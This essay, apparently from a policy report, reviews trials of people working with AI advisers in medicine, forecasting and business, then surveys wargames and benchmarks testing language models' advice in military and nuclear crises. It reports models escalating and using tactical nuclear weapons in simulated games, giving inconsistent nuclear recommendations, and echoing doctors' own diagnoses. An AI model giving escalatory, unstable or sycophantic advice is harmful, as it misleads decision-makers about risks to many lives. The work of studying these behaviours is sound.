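Of these fields, medical diagnosis is the closest to the adviser's job, because a doctor also has to explain scattered evidence and recommend what to do next. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. Physicians with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

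Some of the same researchers suspected that the doctors had not known how to use the model, so they changed how the two worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its answer with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise both. One group saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the other answered first. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82, compared with 75 for doctors with only conventional resources such as Google. The AI alone averaged 87.

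This is a much better result than in 2024, on the same cases and with the same marking scheme. The AI alone had scored about as well in the earlier trial, so the researchers credit the redesign. They may be right, but the 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, before those doctors saw the AI's opinion, according to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Some people improve on any second look at a case, and no group took a second look without AI.

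It is still unclear whether the AI should go first. The three-point difference in total scores could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did 8.9 per cent better. That result counts somewhat against the advice to write down one's own options before opening the software. But the doctors were trying to score well on a case, while the chief also wanted to find out whether the software had left something off the list.

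In the AI-second group, doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the transcripts show that the AI often failed to follow the instruction to analyse the case independently. In 48 per cent of the cases sampled, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had seen only the case. An intelligence officer who tells a model what she thinks before asking for a second opinion may get her own opinion back, and she will probably feel more certain of it. Almost all the doctors in both groups said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. In the AI-second group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

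These doctors had little chance of synergy, because the AI was better at the written cases and the text gave both of them all the relevant information. In a clinic, the doctor can also see how ill the patient looks.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenyan clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers rated the assisted officers' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of the assisted officers' patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and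 officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the range of uncertainty includes no effect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support (2025)*, an earlier study of the same tool, reported more encouraging results, with 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Both findings can be true because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a rash recover whatever the officer writes down, so better decisions may prevent only a few failures per thousand patients. The gap between the two measures is a warning for military advice, since a panel of retired generals could rate AI-assisted briefings as clearer and more thorough without anyone learning whether the advice led to better decisions.

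The Kenyan researchers also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. Experts judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284. Much of this looks like algorithm aversion, but the experts were reading records, while the officers had met the patients and knew which drugs were in stock. Some of the choices judged unjustified may have had reasons that nobody wrote down. A staff that audits cases where a military adviser departed from the software's advice will face the same difficulty.

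### Dividing the work in breast screening

The clearest success in medicine comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI therefore determined how much human attention each image received, but radiologists still read all of them.

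The trial randomised 105,934 women. Screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, are a harder test because many of them are tumours that the screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual method, and they did. AusDoc's headline figure of 12 per cent fewer interval cancers rests on a difference of about eleven women, so it is less certain than it sounds.

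This team had several advantages. The software only had to rank images by risk, a narrow task with an enormous number of past examples, and a hospital finds out within a couple of years which of its all-clear results were wrong. A wrong score also did limited damage, since at least one radiologist would look at the image anyway. A watch officer could use a similar scheme to decide which of four hundred boats in the strait a second person should check, but it would not help decide whether the navy should be there.

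### Catching the machine's errors

Radiologists do far worse when the AI gives them a wrong answer before they have settled on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. An error rate of 12 in 40 is higher than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens. But it shows that experience only partly protects experts from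 wrong advice, even on the kind of images they read every working day.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what catching errors has to achieve. Assume that a doctor never rejects an answer on which she and the AI already agree. Her final score can then differ from the AI's only in cases where she overrules it. Each correct overruling puts her one case ahead of the AI and each mistaken one puts her one case behind, so she beats the AI only if

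$$N(\text{AI wrongly overruled}) < N(\text{AI rightly overruled})$$

By the same reasoning, she scores higher than she would alone only if the AI is right more often than wrong when she defers to it, and synergy requires both conditions.

Doctors met the second condition in all seven sets of clinical data, but met the first in only three, which were the three sets with synergy. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Their final answers were 77 per cent correct, compared with 76 per cent without the AI and 80 per cent for the AI alone. Specialists examining videos of the bowel wall for signs of cancer overruled the AI rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. Their final answers were 80 per cent correct, compared with 77 per cent without the AI and 73 per cent for the AI alone.

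Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was stronger than the people it advised in all four failures and in none of the three successes. However, the figures for the knee scans fit another explanation at least as well, which is that the radiologists were willing to correct the AI but chose the wrong cases. They overruled it hundreds of times.

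A general staff could count how often its advisers were right or wrong to overrule the AI, but only for forecasts whose outcomes later become known.

### Forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are closer in subject to strategic advice, since they ask about elections, ceasefires and prices whose outcomes are not yet known. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One version of the assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. Another was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often such events usually happen. The control group used a weaker model that did not discuss forecasts. Compared with the control group, both assistants improved accuracy by between 24 and 28 per cent.

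Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. With one unusual question left out, the improvement was 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the bad one. Perhaps people ignored the poor advice and benefited from arguing with the assistant. Or perhaps six questions are too few to tell good advice from bad. Either way, an adviser who feels that a model is helping her has learned little about whether its estimates are sound.

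Forecasting contests suggest that AI is catching up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, puts the same questions to models and to superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which for a single event is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 per cent forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. In October 2025 superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. A system from the British company Mantic had already finished eighth in a summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the human entrants. AI companies have replaced their models several times since October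 2025, so advisers can't assume that the gap is still the same.

These contests reward skills that an intelligence staff also needs, such as looking up base rates and updating on the news, but everyone in them works from public information. They also favour questions that resolve within months and that anyone can settle by checking a website. "Will the two governments sign an agreement by 1 March?" is a better tournament question than "Would escorting the tankers make the coastal state more cautious?", because we could observe what happens with the escorts or without them, but not both.

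Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have long compared several computer models and used their judgement to issue an official forecast, which single models rarely beat. In 2025 they could also consult a hurricane model from Google DeepMind. In early comparisons after the Atlantic season, that model's storm-track forecasts had smaller errors than the official ones. If the final figures agree, the model improved the forecasters' work but would have done slightly better without them, which is the most common result in the meta-analyses.

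Part of the gap may be deliberate. Forecasters avoid changing the predicted track back and forth every few hours, because people deciding whether to evacuate would stop trusting the forecast. This restraint makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. When Hurricane Melissa was approaching Jamaica in October 2025, the forecaster on duty noted that about 40 of 50 runs of the DeepMind model had it reaching Category 5, the highest, and wrote that he was not ready to forecast that yet. He predicted a Category 4, already a bold forecast for a storm that was still much weaker. Melissa reached Category 5. One storm can't show whether his caution was a mistake in general, but the Center will have dozens of others to check it against, and storms don't change in response to forecasts.

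### Consultants, managers and shopkeepers

Business experiments are useful here because the problems are open-ended and the users are often confident and short of time. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On tasks about inventing and launching a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster and graders rated their work about 40 per cent higher, with the weaker consultants gaining most.

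The researchers designed another task so that the AI would get it wrong. Consultants had to say which of a company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and notes of interviews with its managers. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a careful reading of the interviews showed that it was misleading. Consultants without AI got the answer right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those with AI and 60 per cent for those who had also received some training in how to use it. One experiment is weak evidence about training, but it suggests that a short course in prompting can raise people's trust in a model faster than their ability to check it.

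This failure should worry a general staff more than ordinary AI errors, because the staff's own evidence takes the same form. The figures on an adversary's missiles are in a tidy table, while the reason to doubt them may be one remark in an attaché's report.

Dell'Acqua and a different group of colleagues reported a more favorable result in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. They gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product development problems, and individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. This was creative work, in which a person can read ten suggestions and discard nine with little harm.

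In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide, and tracked their sales and profits over five months. The AI mentor had no effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling lost about 8 per cent. Judging by the logs, the struggling owners asked about much harder problems. They may also have been less able to tell which suggestions would suit their business, but the trial can't show whether this was so.

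The results for the Kenyan owners are the reverse of those at Boston Consulting Group, where AI helped the weaker consultants most. One likely reason is that the consultants handed in a document, which the AI could largely write for them, whereas an owner had to choose one piece of advice, carry it out and live with the result. Strategic advisers are in the owner's position. If a weak staff produced a polished paper, a minister might not notice the staff's weakness, which would be worse than receiving a paper that was visibly poor.

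José Parra-Moyano and colleagues described a smaller test in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chip maker Nvidia a month ahead, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and predicted again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the managers who had talked to colleagues. The test covered only one company and one month, so the direction of the error could be chance. The market is a less likely explanation for the rise in confidence, which also matches what the doctors reported.

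### Which conditions hold in strategic advice

These trials suggest that a person working with an AI does well when the person is about as good as the AI or better, knows something it doesn't, or can tell when it is wrong. People learn to recognize a tool's errors through feedback. Some of these conditions hold for parts of a military adviser's work, and others for almost none of it.

| Condition | In the trials | In advice on using force |
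|---|---|---|
| Somebody can mark the answer | Nearly always, since researchers need a score | For counts of ships and fuel, yes. For the main recommendation, no |
| Feedback comes soon | Days for hurricanes, a year or two for screening | Only for short-range forecasts, such as tomorrow's patrols |
| There are many similar cases | Very many mammograms, fewer storms | For tracking and logistics, but not for decisions to go to war |
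| People know whether the expert or the AI is better | Yes, once somebody has tested both | Unknown for an adversary's intentions |
| The expert has private information | Not in written medical cases or public tournaments | Often, from contacts, secret reports and talks with ministers |
| The expert can recognise the AI's errors | Sometimes, and less often when the AI is stronger | For plans that a staff can check, but doubtful for intentions |
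| The work divides into separate parts | Yes in breast screening, seldom elsewhere | Partly, though the choice of options affects everything after it |
| The thing being predicted does not react | True of tumours and storms | False, because the adversary watches and adapts |

Strategic advice looks better placed than most of the trials in only one row, private information. A chief of defence who has met the foreign admiral can bring the team information of her own, which the doctors, working from written cases, could not. This advantage is smaller if she overrates what she learned at a dinner five years ago, and it will shrink further as the Pentagon connects language models to its classified networks.

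The first row complicates all the others. Researchers study tasks that they can mark, and companies can most easily train and test an AI on those same tasks. The trials therefore probably make AI look stronger, compared with an expert, than it would be at judging a foreign leader's resolve. They may also make the expert look stronger than a strategic adviser would be. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists more often than not, and radiologists get far more feedback than a strategic adviser does.

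The participants also had little at stake. Everett and colleagues paid their doctors $100 or $199 for an hour's work on cases whose patients had been treated long before. Danger might make an adviser check the AI more carefully or more readily accept anything that sounds confident, and none of these trials could show which.

### When the AI becomes the stronger party

Models are overtaking experts on a growing number of tasks. The split in the 2024 meta-analysis implies that an adviser who improves on a model's forecasts this year may make them worse two years later, with the same habits and the same good faith, because the model has improved. She would be unlikely to notice, because people gain most from AI that outperforms them, and so she would be doing better than ever compared with her own unaided work.

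Some doctors already conclude that the expert should step aside. In an essay for the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors alone or doctors who control an AI, at least for thinking tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. In one comparison, an OpenAI model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of the subset they tried. Emanuel and his co-authors add that algorithm aversion is strongest among the most expert decision-makers, and that regular use of AI may erode the skills needed to supervise it.

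Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Two of the four authors also invest in or work for companies that would profit from autonomous care. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, urge caution about similar claims because the company that built the model often ran the test. In a much-quoted comparison from a Microsoft team, an AI system solved at least 80 per cent of 304 difficult cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. However, the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague. A fair comparison between a model and a chief of defence would have to let the chief consult her staff.

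In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His argument rests on what patients want and doesn't show that the doctor makes the diagnosis more accurate. Ranji makes a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, where he says that medicine's decades of work on improving quality give reason to be careful about such predictions. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the notes were better but there was no clear change in how many patients recovered.

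Governments face a choice that differs somewhat from the one the *JAMA* essay describes. No minister can hold an AI accountable for a war, so governments will keep human advisers however well AI scores. The relevant test for an adviser's advice as a whole is therefore whether she does better with AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this augmentation and accept it as a sensible measure where law or ethics rules out full automation. But AI alone is a real option for some parts of her advice, and for those she should care about synergy, meaning whether she and the AI together do better than either would alone.

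Harassment of convoys in the strait could become such a piece. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the staff records 200 daily forecasts of whether the coastal state's boats will approach a convoy. The model is right on 160 days. The duty officer overrules it on 50 days, rightly on 20 and wrongly on 30, so the forecasts that reach the chief are right on only 150 days. The staff should then pass on the model's forecast unchanged unless the officer can name a fact the model lacked, such as an intercepted order. Suppose the records also show that she was right 15 times out of 18 when she could name such a fact, but only 5 times out of 32 when she couldn't. The rule would then be justified, because it would have raised the total to 172, compared with 160 for the model alone and 150 when the officer could overrule it freely.

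The staff can't do the same calculation for whether the coastal state's leaders would go to war over the strait, and 200 days of forecasts about patrol boats are very little evidence of how well the model would answer that question. But after six months of good forecasts, people in the room will be inclined to believe the model's answer.

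## Testing a model's advice on crises before using it

Since past wars are too few to test a model on, the chief's staff can give it invented crises and see how it behaves. They can check whether it leans towards or away from force, whether it gives the same answer when they reword the question, and whether its advice changes with the country it is advising. These tests can show that the advice depends on things that shouldn't matter, which is a good reason not to rely on it, but they don't show that the advice is right.

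### The first wargames, in 2024

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people or AI models make decisions and see the consequences. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in which language models controlled every country. Elbaum and Panter describe the setup in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Eight copies of one model each played a nation with its own history and aims. Over 14 simulated days, they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model worked out the effects and reported them to all the players. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. Some games began in peacetime, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

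All five models escalated early, and none had reduced the tension by the end. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base performed worst. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. The commercial models that officers use today have generally had this training, so GPT-4-Base's record is weak evidence of how they would behave. The other four included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, which are now several generations old.

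Max Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which gave language models and national-security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive. The inability to tell opponents apart matters more to an adviser than the average level of aggression, because she can correct for a known bias, but advice that treats all adversaries alike is of no use to her.

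### Models as leaders of nuclear powers

Payne's own experiment used newer models. In 21 games totaling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one.

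The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the accident rule raised to all-out war. Eight of the available actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 per cent of games without a deadline to every game with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to three-quarters. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, strategic advice usually has a deadline, and a staff that tested GPT-5.2 only on slow-moving crises would have thought it restrained.

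Payne calls the missing concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but they are weaker evidence than they look because the rules of the game explain some of the pattern. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The rules offered no reward for settling. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In Payne's game, he would have lost territory by making that offer unless Khrushchev gave up at least as much on the same turn.

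### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests and the one most like asking for advice. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied the countries in the scenarios and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each prompt listed options and asked the model to recommend what the country should do. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. More than half of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells language models to the US military, but the team does not conclude that any of the models is suited to nuclear decisions.

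In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent and 23 per cent of their answers respectively. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

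The models often changed their advice when nothing had changed except the order of the options.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

The percentages are shares of the crisis prompts. An officer who asked DeepSeek once and received a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike might well have received a milder one if they had asked again a minute later. 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which its five answers were split between nuclear and milder recommendations.

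The simple agreement rate can mislead, because a model that recommends the same thing in every scenario will always agree with itself. Jensen and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement between the runs and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the model's answers were assigned to the prompts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the crisis scenarios Gemini scored 0.78 and DeepSeek 0.46. But alpha can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. On whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, DeepSeek almost always answered no, and its alpha was about zero even though its runs agreed on nearly every prompt. A staff should therefore look at both alpha and how often the runs agree.

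Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all, yet it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements 69 per cent of the time. Behaviour on one kind of question was a poor guide to behaviour on another, so a staff that wants help with a maritime crisis should test the model on maritime crises.

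The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea, 20 per cent of those to Pakistan and about 10 per cent of those to the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may be justified, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use in its doctrine, and in a sample of answers that the researchers read, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A difference between countries does not prove bias by itself, but it is a reason to read the model's explanations.

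The pattern also differs between tests. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, covered foreign policy more broadly, and models were most aggressive in it when they acted for the United States or Britain. The two tests used different models and options, so their results don't contradict each other. But nobody should rely on a general rule such as "models are soft on America" in a crisis.

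The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM when the prompt said that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was one possible response. The other five models showed no significant change.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to count but leave out much of what an adviser would want to hear. When the researchers repeated some prompts and allowed "none of the above", the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, as a diplomat might have.

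### What tips a model towards intervention

A model can lean towards force for good or bad reasons. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, looked for the reasons with a conjoint experiment, which varies several facts in a story independently and measures how much each one changes the answer. GPT-4o-mini played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and scored its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. Chupilkin combined five stories with high and low versions of seven facts, giving 5 × 2⁷ = 640 combinations, and ran each one 100 times.

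| Fact | Low version | High version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public support at home | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| Condemnation abroad | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
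| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

Good polls and good odds together add about 48 points, while all four drawbacks together subtract about 29. Chupilkin finds it worrying that civilian deaths have the least weight. They may matter least to the model, but the design exaggerates this, because the high version has only about twice as many civilian deaths as the low one but ten times as many military deaths. The weights therefore depend on the size of these gaps as well as on the model.

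Chupilkin's figures hardly support his claim that the results are "remarkably consistent" across models. He ran one of the stories, a war over spheres of influence, on four more models. The average score for willingness to invade was 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. No fact in the story changed GPT-4o's score by more than about 2 points. Claude Sonnet 3.5's score fell when victory was likely and rose by 19 points when the window of opportunity was closing. These models are old now, but any staff could run the same experiment on a current one in an afternoon. Testing how much opinion polls affect the model's advice might be especially useful, since a minister wants military advice from the chief of defence and can read the polls himself.

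Comparisons with people are harder to set up. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students had received in four simulations run by American universities. The simulations covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six actions, so picking at random would match the students roughly as often as the models did in the second round.

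Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation is that the models may have had no first-round results to respond to. The published prompt asks the model for both rounds in a single answer, whereas the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. And since the people were students, low agreement with them doesn't show that the models were wrong.

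In the same study, the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation, yet their actions became significantly more severe in the second round. The students escalated too, so the scenarios probably account for part of the rise. Even so, an adviser who judges a model by the tone of its explanations will think it milder than it is. She should look at the recommended action first, with the explanation covered.

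A model's advice can also become more severe during a long session. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which three models chose targets. The models' tolerance of civilian casualties rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. Tests with a single question and answer would miss this increase.

### Turning the escalation down

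Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is overdone, because users can reduce escalation themselves. They rebuilt Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two ways of reducing escalation that need no technical skill.

The first was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When a model picks its next word, it gives each candidate *i* a score *z*ᵢ and chooses it with probability

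$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model would write "escort" 60 per cent of the time and "wait" 40 per cent. At *T* = 0.5 it writes "escort" 69 per cent of the time, and at *T* = 0.01 practically always. In the wargame, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33, which is 48 per cent below where it started.

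The other remedy was to add a few lines to the instructions. Adding fifty words of research findings about escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking the adversary lowered it by 28 per cent, and asking it to write down strategies for de-escalation lowered it by 57 per cent. With that last instruction, the model took no nuclear actions. Without it, each nation had averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six across ten games of eight nations.

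These are large effects for so little effort, but they come from one model in one peacetime scenario, with ten games for each setting. Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more readily than the models officers use. That is reasonable, although a model that escalates more without the remedies also has more room to improve with them. Even with the remedies, the nations escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

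Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer but doesn't make that answer wiser. If the most likely word in the example had been "strike", the model at a low temperature would have recommended a strike every time and passed any test of consistency. Jensen and others set the temperature to zero throughout their earlier benchmark and still found large differences between models.

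The instruction to think about de-escalation shows how easily whoever writes the prompt can steer the advice. The wargame didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so nobody knows how much less they achieved, if at all, in exchange for lower escalation scores. A chief of defence wants to hear when firmness would work as well as when it would backfire. If her staff have told the model to favour calm, she should know that before she reads its recommendation, just as she would want to know if a colonel advising her had the same leaning.

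### Playing a leader and advising one

Apart from the benchmark, these studies mostly had the model make decisions rather than give advice, and a model that escalates when it plays a state may still advise caution. Payne's prompts gave one leader a reputation for bravado and high risk tolerance and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The game also rewarded escalation, so playing such a part well might have required threats.

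The figures seem to fit this objection, but they don't settle it. When Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations, models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of crisis answers, while tactical nuclear weapons were used in nearly all of Payne's games. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to the model's role. For example, a game in which the models choose again on every turn, for up to 40 turns, offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Settling the matter would take an experiment that gives the same models the same crises, once as the leader and once as the leader's adviser.

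There is some direct evidence about models as advisers. In work that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often after reasoning in Japanese than in English. Outside military affairs, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested whether a model would advise a company to put more money into a course it had already chosen. In each of 2,000 scenarios, a vice-president proposed an investment plan and the model responded. It supported further commitment in 26 per cent of scenarios overall, but the rate varied enormously with the circumstances. The model never agreed when earlier results had been bad and the vice-president wanted to invest more, but it favoured further commitment in 429 of 500 cases when results had been good and he proposed what the researchers classed as a rational shift.

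So the model's advice depended heavily on what its human colleague had just proposed, and it tended to advise against it. In the medical trial described earlier, a model that saw the doctors' diagnoses tended to repeat them. The user's opinion affected the answer in both of these otherwise different cases, and a staff can't tell in advance whether a model will lean towards that opinion or away from it. The staff should therefore run each test question once with no opinion attached, once with the adviser in favour of the option and once with her against it.

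None of these experiments gave the model's advice to an officer who then had to advise someone else. Jensen and colleagues list that as future work, along with collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. An officer might filter out a reckless recommendation, or it might shift her sense of what counts as moderate.

The objection also fails when advisers ask a model to play the adversary, which they are likely to do because imagining the other side's next move is a large part of their job. Payne's results apply directly to this use. If the chief asks a model to play the coastal state's leaders and it never backs down, she may conclude that they won't either, when she has learned only how the model plays this sort of game. Before using a model this way, the staff should have it play several leaders who backed down in past crises, with names and details changed so that it can't just recall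 what happened.

### Checking scope, data and the people involved

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has listed what commanders should check before they rely on an AI decision-support system, grouped under scope, data, and the interaction between people and machine. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) frames the same checks as questions. The list and the paper are both meant for commanders running a campaign, but a strategic adviser's staff could turn their advice into a procedure.

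1. Write down the task, and what the model is not to do. "Help with the strait" is too broad to test, while "suggest explanations for the tanker seizures and say what evidence would separate them" is narrow enough. Probasco and colleagues worry about general-purpose assistants that can do a bit of everything, because users will stretch them to tasks that nobody has tested. The staff should also separate questions that depend on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from questions about what people will do. The second kind needs far more scrutiny, and some of the uncertainty will never go away. A thousand tosses of a fair coin can establish that heads comes up half the time without telling anyone how the next toss will land.
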